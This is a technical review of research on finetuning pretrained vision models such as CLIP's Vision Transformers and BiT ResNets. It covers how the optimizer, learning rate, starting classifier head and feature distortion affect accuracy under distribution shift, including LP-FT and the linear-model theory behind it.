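Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, compared the two optimizers on seven pretrained models and five datasets with shifts. They tried six learning rates for each optimizer and used accuracy on validation images from the original distribution to choose the best one and decide when to stop training. Every run started with a randomly initialized head. The main comparison took over 600 finetuning runs.

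The table gives shifted accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/16. The last column is for SGD with the model's first layer frozen.

| Dataset | Change from training to shifted test images | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | New subtypes of each animal, such as polar bears instead of black bears | 80.0% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds no longer go with the type of bird | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
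| DomainNet | Sketches to real images | 72.8% | 89.2% | 88.2% |
| FMoW | Satellite images of the whole world to later ones of Africa | 37.3% | 40.7% | 40.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from different hospitals | 86.8% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Average | | 67.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |

On the original distributions, SGD averaged 90.0% accuracy and the two alternatives each averaged 92.1%, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap on shifted data was about 8 points.

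The gap is larger for CLIP's ViT-L/14. Its average shifted accuracy was 66.8% with SGD, 82.2% with AdamW, and 83.0% with SGD and a frozen first layer. Freezing added 16.2 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 14.3. On shifted data, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one with SGD but 6.2 points better with AdamW, so comparing the two with SGD alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that the larger model is no more robust.

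Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for each optimizer, so a single bad learning rate can't explain SGD's poor results. But they chose among the six by accuracy on the original data. The ImageNet sweep suggests that this can miss the learning rate that works best on shifted data, so the selection rule could account for some of SGD's deficit.

Averaged over all seven models, shifted accuracy was 76.0% with AdamW and 72.0% with SGD, but on two ResNets, which are older convolutional networks, the optimizers were within half a point of each other. SGD also did well when the finetuning images resembled the pretraining images. For example, Living-17 takes its images from ImageNet, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. ConvNeXt scored 94.0% on Living-17's shifted images with SGD and 90.3% with AdamW.

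### Large gradients in the first layer

The embedding layer, the first layer of a Vision Transformer, turns each patch of pixels into a list of numbers for the later layers. Freezing it removes nearly all of SGD's deficit, which is surprising because it contains only about 0.7% of ViT-B/16's weights. This happens because the two optimizers set the size of each step differently.

Without momentum, SGD changes a weight θ with gradient *g* and learning rate η by

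θ ← θ − η*g*.

AdamW keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of its square. Leaving out weight decay and small corrections, it uses

θ ← θ − η*m* / √*v*.

If the gradient stays at 5, then *m* and √*v* are both 5, so AdamW moves the weight by η. If the gradient stays at 1, AdamW also moves it by η. SGD moves the weight by 5η in the first case and by η in the second.

Kumar and colleagues measured the average size of the gradients in each layer before finetuning. In the Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer's gradients were much larger than those of the other pretrained layers, about five times as large in CLIP's ViT-B/16. SGD applies one learning rate to the whole network, so a rate high enough to train the later layers changes the first layer too much. This is probably harmful because early layers tend to hold general features that remain useful on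 other kinds of images.

Large gradients and poor results might occur together for some other reason, so the team changed the training of ViT-B/16 in several ways to test the explanation:

- SGD with a learning rate five times lower in the first layer alone averaged 75.0% on shifted data, compared with 67.9% for plain SGD.
- Weight decay, which AdamW includes and their plain SGD does not, left SGD at 67.8%.
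- SGD without momentum scored 67.9%.
- Freezing the first layer under AdamW gave 75.5%, slightly below the 76.0% of ordinary AdamW.

These results support the explanation well. Slowing or freezing the first layer helps SGD, and freezing it doesn't help AdamW, which already limits that layer's movement. The results for two other optimizers, LAMB and LARS, fit the explanation less well. Both rescale the steps layer by layer, which should also limit the first layer's movement, but they averaged only 73.2% and 69.6%.

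### Where the large gradients come from

The older ResNets did not have unusually large gradients in the first layer. Unlike the newer models, they were pretrained with SGD instead of AdamW, and their first layer scans overlapping regions of the image instead of separate patches. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kumar and colleagues pretrained four versions of a ResNet-50, one for each combination of optimizer and first layer, and finetuned each on the five datasets. The table shows average accuracy on the shifted data.

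| Pretraining optimizer | First layer | Finetuned with SGD | Finetuned with AdamW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Overlapping regions | 69.6% | 69.5% | −0.1 |
| SGD | Separate patches | 70.8% | 69.0% | −1.8 |
| AdamW | Overlapping regions | 66.0% | 67.3% | +1.3 |
| AdamW | Separate patches | 68.5% | 69.4% | +0.9 |

AdamW was the better finetuning optimizer only for the networks pretrained with AdamW. The first layer's gradients were also larger than the other layers' after pretraining with AdamW, but smaller after pretraining with SGD. The type of first layer made little difference to their relative size. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the key factor is a mismatch between the pretraining and finetuning optimizers.

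The experiment is good evidence about the source of the large gradients, but weaker evidence about their effect on accuracy. AdamW's advantage over SGD is only 0.9 to 1.3 points, compared with 8.1 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 15.4 for its ViT-L/14. The advantage also depends heavily on Waterbirds, where AdamW beat SGD by 8.7 and 7.8 points on the two networks pretrained with AdamW. On the other four datasets combined, AdamW did slightly worse than SGD on both networks. The optimizer mismatch may matter more in Vision Transformers or after pretraining on far more data, but this experiment didn't test either.

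The gap between SGD and AdamW also depends on the starting head. Kumar and colleagues tried LP-FT on ViT-B/16, training the head by linear probing before they finetuned the whole model. Average accuracy on shifted data was then 75.0% with SGD and 75.7% with AdamW. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 0.7, so most of SGD's deficit appears only when the head starts out random. SGD with a frozen first layer did best with LP-FT, at 77.5%.

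For this reason, the 8-point gap may not carry over to the ImageNet experiments, which start from the zero-shot head. Wortsman and colleagues report that AdamW did slightly better than SGD with momentum when they finetuned ALIGN. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that found no difference between the optimizers for finetuning on ImageNet, but that work did not use CLIP.

### How much is chance

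A difference between settings means something only if it is clearly larger than the difference between runs that vary only in their random seed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, finetuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with three seeds. They followed Wortsman and colleagues' recipe, including its learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the differences between their runs show how much that recipe's results vary by chance.

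| Test set | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.35% | 0.11 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.89% | 0.13 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.32% | 0.10 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 45.45% | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | 50.14% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.63% | 0.11 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 53.69% | 0.04 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a difference of 8 points on shifted data is far too large to be seed noise. The 0.3-point difference on ImageNet could be noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.11 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and 0.3 is less than twice that. With one run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and one at 3 × 10⁻⁶, a reader could barely tell from ImageNet accuracy that the settings differed.

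Seed noise is much larger in some results than in others. Kumar and colleagues repeated their ViT-B/16 runs three times and calculated 90% confidence intervals. On DomainNet's shifted images, accuracy was 72.8% ± 18.0 with SGD and 89.2% ± 1.1 with AdamW, so SGD's average of 67.9% across datasets is uncertain. Without DomainNet, the average gap between the optimizers shrinks from 8.1 points to 6.1. This remaining gap is more certain, since the intervals don't overlap on Waterbirds, FMoW or Camelyon17, though on Living-17 they nearly touch, at 80.0% ± 1.3 and 82.8% ± 1.2.

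SGD's instability is a drawback in this setting because practitioners normally finetune only once or a few times. An optimizer that sometimes fails badly on shifted data is risky even if its best runs are good. The instability is partly visible in original accuracy on DomainNet, which is 88.8% ± 7.1 for SGD and 95.0% ± 0.1 for AdamW.

Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty that discourages a model's predictions from varying in complicated ways along a straight line between two training images. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.35% to 82.19% and average shifted accuracy from 53.69% to 55.29%, while roughly doubling the training time. The 1.6-point gain in shifted accuracy is well outside the variation between seeds, but it leaves the model below the zero-shot model's 58.1%. It is also much smaller than the gain of up to 8 points that Wortsman and colleagues got from a lower learning rate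 without extra computation. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with and without the penalty. It is unknown whether the penalty would still help at a learning rate that lowers shifted accuracy less, and the same doubt applies to any method that has only been shown to beat this baseline.

### The same baseline in different papers

Papers on robust finetuning usually include ordinary full finetuning as a baseline. The published baselines for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet have very similar original accuracy, but their shifted accuracy varies much more. Because the papers report results on different test sets, the table gives averages with and without ObjectNet.

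| Result from | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Four sets, without ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3% | 53.8% | 54.9% | 36.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.7% | 54.6% | 36.6% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 81.4% | 54.8% | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, as listed by Morelli and colleagues | 81.3% | – | 59.1% | 44.5% |

In the first two rows, different groups used the same recipe, and their averages over the five test sets differ by only 0.1 points. The largest difference on a single test set is 0.9 points, on ImageNet Sketch. So the recipe is reproducible, and large disagreements between papers probably reflect differences in what the researchers did.

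Some of the disagreement comes from how the papers measured the zero-shot model, not from finetuning. Goyal and colleagues report 58.7% accuracy for it on the five shifted sets, and Wortsman and colleagues report 58.1%, although both tested the same published weights. Differences in details such as prompt wording can cause a gap of this size. Relative to each paper's own zero-shot accuracy, full finetuning lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in one paper and 4.3 in the other. The two results are therefore closer than the table suggests, even though Goyal and colleagues searched over learning rates and stopped early.

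Kim and colleagues' finetuned model lost almost no accuracy relative to its own zero-shot accuracy, so a different starting measurement can't explain their result.

The starting head is a plausible explanation for the better result. Kumar and colleagues found that replacing a random head with a trained one raised SGD's average shifted accuracy by 7.1 points, but made almost no difference with AdamW. The learning rate is equally plausible, since it can change shifted accuracy by up to 8 points while ImageNet accuracy stays near 81%. Training length, stopping rule and augmentation may also differ between the groups, so the table can't show which of these settings produced the better result.

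Differences between baselines make it hard to compare methods across papers. On the four shared sets, the baselines of Wortsman and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues differ by more than 4 points. A new method that scores 58% on these sets would appear about 3 points better than the Wortsman baseline but about 1 point worse than the Kim baseline.

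## Robustness followed through the course of finetuning

Sweeps over learning rates and optimizers compare finished models. Testing a model repeatedly during finetuning shows when its robustness declines, and whether its accuracy on shifted data falls or only grows more slowly than its accuracy on unshifted data.

### CLIP with more and more ImageNet labels

Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe from scratch on ViT-L/14@336px, which raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it somewhat on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues list the results for each test set.

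| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3% | 71.8% | −1.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed on two other sets, which are made of video frames. Of the four sets where accuracy fell, ImageNet-A had the smallest drop, but under full finetuning it had the largest, at 12.3 points. Most of that larger drop therefore probably comes from changes to the image encoder rather than from the new head.

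Radford and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images per class from one to 128, and then used the full training set. Effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a baseline trend line predicts, fell as the number of images increased. With 16 images per class, the probe matched the zero-shot model's accuracy on ImageNet but was already less robust.

### A rise, a peak and a decline

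Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every epoch. Most of their models came from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They finetuned these on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes. They also took six other convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned them on CIFAR-10. The shifted test set for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the original test set.

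The pretrained models' effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak and then shrank. Networks trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any point. On ImageNet-V2, the BiT models' effective robustness had disappeared by the time training converged, but the largest JFT model retained some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Andreassen and colleagues (2022) stress this difference in the journal version of the paper but have no explanation for it.

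Accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets kept rising while effective robustness fell. Stopping finetuning at peak effective robustness would therefore give a model that is less accurate on both than one finetuned further.

For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line

logit(shifted) = 0.9225 × logit(original) − 0.4896.

For the zero-shot CLIP model in the table above, this line predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so the model's effective robustness is 5.9 points. For the linear probe, the line predicts 75.8%, so the effective robustness is 0.1 points. On ImageNet-V2, training the linear probe therefore raised CLIP's accuracy by 5.8 points but removed almost all of its effective robustness.

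The peak comes partly from the formula. In ordinary percentages the line bends, and it is farthest from equal accuracy on both sets in the middle. The next table applies the line to hypothetical models, some with no gap between original and shifted accuracy and others with half the gap that the line predicts.

| Original accuracy | Line's prediction | Effective robustness, no gap | Effective robustness, half the gap closed |
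|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 30% | 21.9% | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 50% | 38.0% | 12.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 70% | 57.2% | 12.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |

A model that always closed half the predicted gap would seem to gain robustness and then lose it during finetuning. Andreassen and colleagues checked for this by dividing effective robustness by the predicted gap. The peak disappeared, and the curves mostly sloped gently downwards. So the decline is real, but the early rise is weaker evidence that finetuning first makes a model more robust.

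### What raises the peak

Andreassen and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on random fractions of JFT and found that peak robustness on CIFAR-10.1 rose with more pretraining data up to about 32 million images, then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because every model had the same number of pretraining steps, too few to benefit from the largest datasets.

For the two larger BiT models, pretraining on JFT gave the highest peak and pretraining on ImageNet alone the lowest. Bigger models also peaked higher, though the smallest BiT model pretrained on ImageNet followed neither trend.

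Some BiT models were finetuned on CIFAR-10 directly after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, while others were finetuned on ImageNet in between. The extra finetuning lowered peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 by about 1 point, so finetuning a model on one dataset can also reduce its robustness on a later task.

The choice of finetuning images also affects robustness. Andreassen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10. The hard images gave the most effective robustness but lower final accuracy. This may reflect the test set more than robustness, since CIFAR-10.1 seems to contain harder images than CIFAR-10, so hard training images would resemble it more closely. They ran each condition only once.

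### Different images, not just more of them

None of the standard ImageNet models in the comparison correctly classified a certain 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. At its peak, the most accurate JFT model classified 10% of these correctly (237 images across 198 classes), and zero-shot CLIP classified about 8% correctly. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 images and saw no pattern.

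The study also measured dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It is low between standard models, which mostly misclassify the same images. It was much higher for zero-shot CLIP and for the JFT model at its peak. Both models may therefore sit above the baseline because they misclassify different images than standard models do.

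Finetuning moved both models towards the standard pattern. The linear probe on CLIP had effective robustness close to zero, but it still disagreed with standard models more than they disagreed with each other. Some of what CLIP learned in pretraining evidently remains, although effective robustness does not reflect it.

### Remedies that failed

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness at high accuracy, and none worked.

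The researchers first hypothesized that the model loses robustness because it forgets its pretraining data. They finetuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while mixing in 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet for every batch of CIFAR-10. Without the ImageNet batches, the model's ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With them, its ImageNet accuracy ended at 63%, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared. Retaining most of the ImageNet accuracy did not preserve robustness, at least for this small network and a test set very similar to CIFAR-10.

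A second approach reused the pretrained classifier head by matching each CIFAR-10 class to ImageNet classes. This made no significant difference, whether or not ImageNet images were mixed into the training data. Penalising changes to the head didn't help either, and a strong penalty stopped the model from becoming accurate.

The team also phased out the easy images during training until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 hard ones remained, but this did not change effective robustness. Switching an accurate model abruptly to hard images raised its effective robustness, but only while lowering its accuracy.

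### Whether the settings matter

Andreassen and colleagues conclude that effective robustness during finetuning is insensitive to the learning rate, the loss, the optimizer and whether training updates the whole network or only the last layer. Wortsman and colleagues, however, conclude that even small changes in settings substantially change the robustness of finetuned models, and their CLIP runs differ by up to 8 points on shifted data.

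The evidence for insensitivity is narrower than the claim. Andreassen and colleagues tried three learning rates and compared full finetuning with last-layer training on each of the six smaller networks, but only with CIFAR-10 as the finetuning data. They compared two losses while training only the last layer of one BiT model, and the peak was higher with squared error than with cross-entropy. They report no comparison of SGD with Adam or AdamW.

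Neither group tested why the results differ, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the two sets of experiments.

The choice of measure can't explain the conflict. The two CLIP runs differed by up to 8 points on shifted data but by only 0.3 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet-V2 line predicts a gap of about 0.4 points in shifted accuracy from that ImageNet difference, so the runs differed nearly as much in effective robustness as in shifted accuracy.

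The frozen encoder better explains why some of the results were similar across training settings. Andreassen and colleagues trained only the head of their pretrained BiT models, so no setting could damage the encoder's features. But this doesn't explain the results for the six smaller networks, because they trained those in full and still got similar results at all three learning rates.

The test sets probably explain more. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are close copies of the original test sets, and recipes that differ greatly elsewhere can look alike on them. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments with ViT-L/14@336px, linear probing and full finetuning scored 75.8% and 76.8% on ImageNet-V2. Measured against the line above, their effective robustness is 0.3 and −0.1 points. The two models are 10.7 points apart on ImageNet-A, so testing only on ImageNet-V2 would hide how much the type of finetuning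 matters.

Differences between the models could also contribute. Kumar and colleagues found almost no gap between SGD and AdamW on BiT ResNets, unlike on CLIP, and their controlled runs suggest that the pretraining optimizer explains this more than the architecture does. But they compared the optimizers at the best learning rate for each method, so their results don't show whether BiT models tolerate a bad one.

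A Vision Transformer does not always lose shifted accuracy during finetuning, either. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k as they finetuned it on one DomainNet image style, such as clip art. Its accuracy on the other styles rose, then levelled off below its accuracy on the finetuning style, and both declined slightly after convergence. Unlike zero-shot CLIP, this model had no ready-made classifier for the task, so it started with little shifted accuracy to lose.

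On balance, the CLIP results are the better guide for finetuning zero-shot models, because they come from such models and include distant shifts. A direct test would be to fully finetune a JFT-pretrained BiT model at several learning rates and compare its accuracy on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

### Early damage and longer training

The learning rate can affect how much zero-shot accuracy CLIP keeps very early in finetuning. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fully finetuned ViT-B/32 on satellite images for six epochs and measured how much of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained. The model kept 55.0% at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but only 3.7% at 10⁻⁴.

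Xia also compared the image features with those of the original model after each epoch, across 48 runs on two datasets. Feature similarity after the first epoch had a rank correlation of 0.959 with final zero-shot accuracy, almost the same as the 0.960 for similarity at the end of training. The median run had made 40% of its total weight change by the end of the first epoch. Zero-shot accuracy was measured on a different task, not on shifted images, and a slower warm-up of the learning rate might delay the damage.

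Further training can still do harm. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025), which also tracks the model at every epoch, reports that in later epochs accuracy on the training classes barely changes, while accuracy on classes absent from finetuning declines and the model's confidence becomes less reliable.

*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) extended the training of several finetuning methods for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The earlier methods overfitted, as their training loss kept falling while the loss on held-out images fell and then rose. Original accuracy also declined, and so did the harmonic mean of original and shifted accuracy. In Andreassen and colleagues' runs, by contrast, both accuracies were still rising as effective robustness shrank.

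The new method kept improving on both measures. It finetunes both encoders with a contrastive loss, applies random transformations to the images and names each transformation in the matching prompt. It also treats every caption of the right class as a correct match. For image *i*, the loss is

loss(*i*) = −(average log-probability of the correct captions) − log ψ(*i*),

where ψ(*i*) is the sum of the exponentiated similarity scores of the correct captions, divided by the same sum for the wrong ones. In the usual version, which has only the first term, the correct captions share one unit of target probability, so each counts for less when there are many. The second term doesn't shrink in this way.

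The varied images are a more likely reason than the modified loss for the lack of overfitting, and the low learning rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ may also help. In tests on the smaller ViT-B/32, adding the loss's second term raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.4% to 79.0% but average shifted accuracy only from 51.0% to 51.1%. Replacing random crops with stronger image transformations, with no change to the prompts, had raised shifted accuracy from 48.9% to 50.7%. The second term also makes the gradients larger, which seems unlikely to restrain a model. Oh and colleagues did not repeat the extended runs with one ingredient removed, so how much each contributes is unknown. Each training step takes up to 1.7 times as long as in ordinary contrastive finetuning.

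## Why the starting classifier matters: the theory of distorted features

In the comparison of SGD and AdamW, most of SGD's deficit on shifted data disappeared when finetuning began with a trained classifier head instead of a random one. Kumar, who led that comparison, had already proposed a reason with Raghunathan and other colleagues in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They argue that when the starting head is poor, finetuning changes the image features, mainly for inputs like the training data. The head adapts to the changed features and then works badly on other inputs, whose features have changed less. They call this feature distortion.

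The theory of distorted features led to LP-FT, which is linear probing followed by full finetuning. LP-FT did well in the original paper's tests, but later experiments with CLIP's Vision Transformers contradict parts of the theory.

### A two-layer linear model

Kumar and colleagues analyse a model simple enough for proofs. The input *x* is a list of numbers, a matrix *B* turns it into a shorter list of features *Bx*, and the head *v* combines the features into one output:

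*f*(*x*) = *v* · *Bx*

Here *B* represents the image encoder, and pretraining supplies its starting value *B*₀. The model outputs a number rather than a class, and training minimises the squared error.

Suppose the model's error on a training example *x* is *e*, the output minus the label. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η then makes these changes:

change in *B* = −2η*e* *v* *x*ᵀ

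change in *v* = −2η*e* *Bx*

The first change alters the features *Bu* of another input *u* by −2η*e* *v* (*x* · *u*). If *u* is perpendicular to every training input, *x* · *u* is zero, so the features of *u* never change. But the model has only one head, so the change in *v* still affects the output for *u*.

The training inputs span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. Finetuning changes the features within this subspace but not in directions perpendicular to it. Kumar and colleagues have in mind a case with about 10,000 input dimensions, training data that span perhaps 5,000 dimensions, and about 100 features.

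### A worked example

In the smallest case, an input has two numbers and the model computes one feature. The correct output is the sum of the inputs, so the true weights are *w* = (1, 1). Pretraining has produced the feature weights *B*₀ = (0.707, 0.707), which point in the right direction and only need scaling. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. The input (0, 1) represents shifted data.

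Linear probing keeps *B*₀ fixed and solves 0.707*v* = 1. This gives *v* = 1.414 and weights *vB*₀ = (1, 1), which are correct for every input.

Full finetuning from *v* = 0 ends somewhere else. The second entry of *B* stays at 0.707, because the training input is zero there. The first entry, *B*₁, changes at a rate proportional to −*ev*, and *v* changes at a rate proportional to −*eB*₁. The squares *v*² and *B*₁² therefore grow at the same rate, and *v*² − |*B*|² keeps its starting value of −1. (This holds for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.) Training stops when the model fits its one example, at *vB*₁ = 1. The two conditions together give

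*B* = (1.132, 0.707), *v* = 0.884, *vB* = (1, 0.625).

The finetuned model is perfect on (1, 0), but it outputs 0.625 instead of 1 on (0, 1), an error of 0.375. The head stopped at 0.884 because *B*₁ had also grown, so a smaller head was enough to fit (1, 0). The feature for (0, 1) had not grown, so the head was too small for it.

Stopping earlier would not help, because the head *v* grows steadily from 0 to 0.884 and the output on (0, 1) is closest to correct at the end of training. If *v* reached 1.414, the value required for the correct output on (0, 1), the conserved quantity implies that *B*₁ would be 1.58, and the output on (1, 0) would be 2.24 instead of 1.

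Finetuning from the probed head changes nothing, because the error is already zero, which makes both gradients zero. The table also lists some other starting heads.

| Starting *v* | Final *v* | Final *B*₁ | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.884 | 1.132 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.132 | 0.884 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 1.3 | 1.326 | 0.754 | 1 | 0.938 |
| 1.414 (probed) | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
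| 2 | 1.941 | 0.515 | 1 | 1.372 |

All five models fit the training example perfectly, so no measurement on that example could distinguish them. A nearly correct head distorts the features only slightly. A head that starts too large causes the opposite error from one that starts too small.

The result also depends on the pretrained features. If *B*₀ is (0.8, 0.6), about 8 degrees off, linear probing outputs 0.75 on (0, 1) and finetuning from zero outputs 0.51. The correct output is 1, so probing still does better. If *B*₀ is (0.6, 0.8), about 8 degrees off in the other direction, probing outputs 1.33 and finetuning outputs 0.73. Finetuning is slightly closer in this case because its error partly cancels the error in the features.

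### The general theorem

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a minimum for the error of full finetuning on shifted data, and the minimum holds at every moment of training. Two quantities matter most:

- The head alignment error is φ² = |(*v*₀ · *v*★)² − (*v*★ · *v*★)²|, where *v*₀ is the starting head and *v*★ the ideal one. It is zero for an ideal head and usually large for a random or zero head. The minimum error rises with it.
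- The feature error ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones, after the best possible rotation. It lowers the minimum, because the two kinds of error can cancel, as they did for (0.6, 0.8).

The proof generalises the example. Finetuning doesn't change the features outside the training subspace, so low error there requires a head close to *v*★. A head that starts far from *v*★ has to change a lot to get there, and because a quantity like *v*² − |*B*|² is conserved, the features inside the subspace have to change too. The model therefore makes errors either inside the training subspace or outside it.

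As the pretrained features approach the ideal, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of full finetuning. When the features are imperfect, full finetuning does better on the original distribution because linear probing can't adapt them.

The proofs make strong assumptions: the network is linear, a single set of features suits both the original and shifted data, pretraining has nearly found those features, and the shifted data include directions that the training data lack entirely. They also assume infinitely small training steps, so lowering the learning rate cannot remove the distortion in this model. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the gains from lower learning rates in the ImageNet sweep, but those gains don't contradict it, because those runs started from the zero-shot head.

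### Linear probing first, then full finetuning

If a poor head causes the distortion, training the head first, as LP-FT does, should help. Practitioners had used this sequence before, though not to protect accuracy on shifted data. LP-FT has little formal support. Kumar and colleagues prove that it avoids distortion when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case the second stage changes nothing. They could not prove an upper limit on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect.

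The case for LP-FT therefore rests on experiments. Kumar and colleagues finetuned models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifts. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, a CLIP ResNet-50 for DomainNet, and, for the other datasets, ResNet-50s pretrained without labels by a method called MoCo. Full finetuning started from a random head. They chose the settings by accuracy on the original data and averaged three runs, except on ImageNet.

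| Shifted test data | Full finetuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL (CIFAR-10's classes from another source) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each class) | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of each animal) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet (sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
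| FMoW (North America to Africa and Europe) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of ImageNet-V2, -R, Sketch and -A | 48.1% | 58.1% | about 60.5% |
| **Average of all ten shifts** | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| **Average original accuracy, six datasets** | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Linear probing beat full finetuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where full finetuning led by 9.6 and 1.8 points. Both are close copies of the original test sets, where the theory predicts that adapting the features should help. LP-FT was best or statistically tied for best on all ten shifts. Its original accuracy was lower than that of full finetuning only on FMoW, at 51.8% compared with 56.5%.

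LP-FT's advantage over full finetuning on shifted data remains when the two methods are equally accurate on the original data. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints that both scored 97.2% on the original test set. On STL, the LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% and the fully finetuned one 81.8%.

On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for full finetuning, but from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LP-FT. They chose the lower rates because LP-FT had done best with them on the other datasets, and they report that the comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the choice. Still, some of LP-FT's 12-point lead on the ImageNet shifts may come from smaller steps rather than the better head. The later optimizer comparison also limits the claim that probing first helps, since it did so there under SGD but not under AdamW.

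### Tests of the mechanism

Among other predictions, Kumar and colleagues tested whether stopping training at the right moment would fix the problem, as it would if the cause were ordinary overfitting. They chose the settings for both methods using the shifted test data, which no practitioner could do. Full finetuning still rose only to 61.3%, and linear probing rose to 67.1%. The exception was FMoW, where full finetuning overtook linear probing, 40.2% to 37.1%.

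On the shifted data in Living-17, linear probing beat full finetuning by 82.2% to 77.8% when the pretrained model was good. With an older MoCo model, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, full finetuning won by 71% to 66%. This is good evidence for the theory's condition that probing does better only when the pretrained features are good.

The most direct test measured how far each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, full finetuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for original images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory predicts that the original images' features will move farther, and they did in nine of ten combinations of dataset and method, all except full finetuning on FMoW. But on Living-17 the shifted images' features still moved 89% as far. In the linear model, features don't move at all for images perpendicular to the training images, so real shifted images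 are evidently far from perpendicular.

LP-FT reduced these distances much more. It moved the Living-17 features by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, nearly 20 times less than full finetuning. Lower learning rates may again explain part of the reduction.

Other ways of limiting changes to the features also helped, but less than LP-FT. On Living-17, a tenfold higher learning rate for the head raised the shifted accuracy of full finetuning from 77.7% to 80.4%, and a penalty on changes to the encoder's weights raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT scored 82.6%. With CLIP models on the same dataset, LP-FT was slightly less accurate than plain linear probing on shifted data. For ViT-B/16, LP-FT scored 86.1%, linear probing 87.6% and full finetuning 81.5%.

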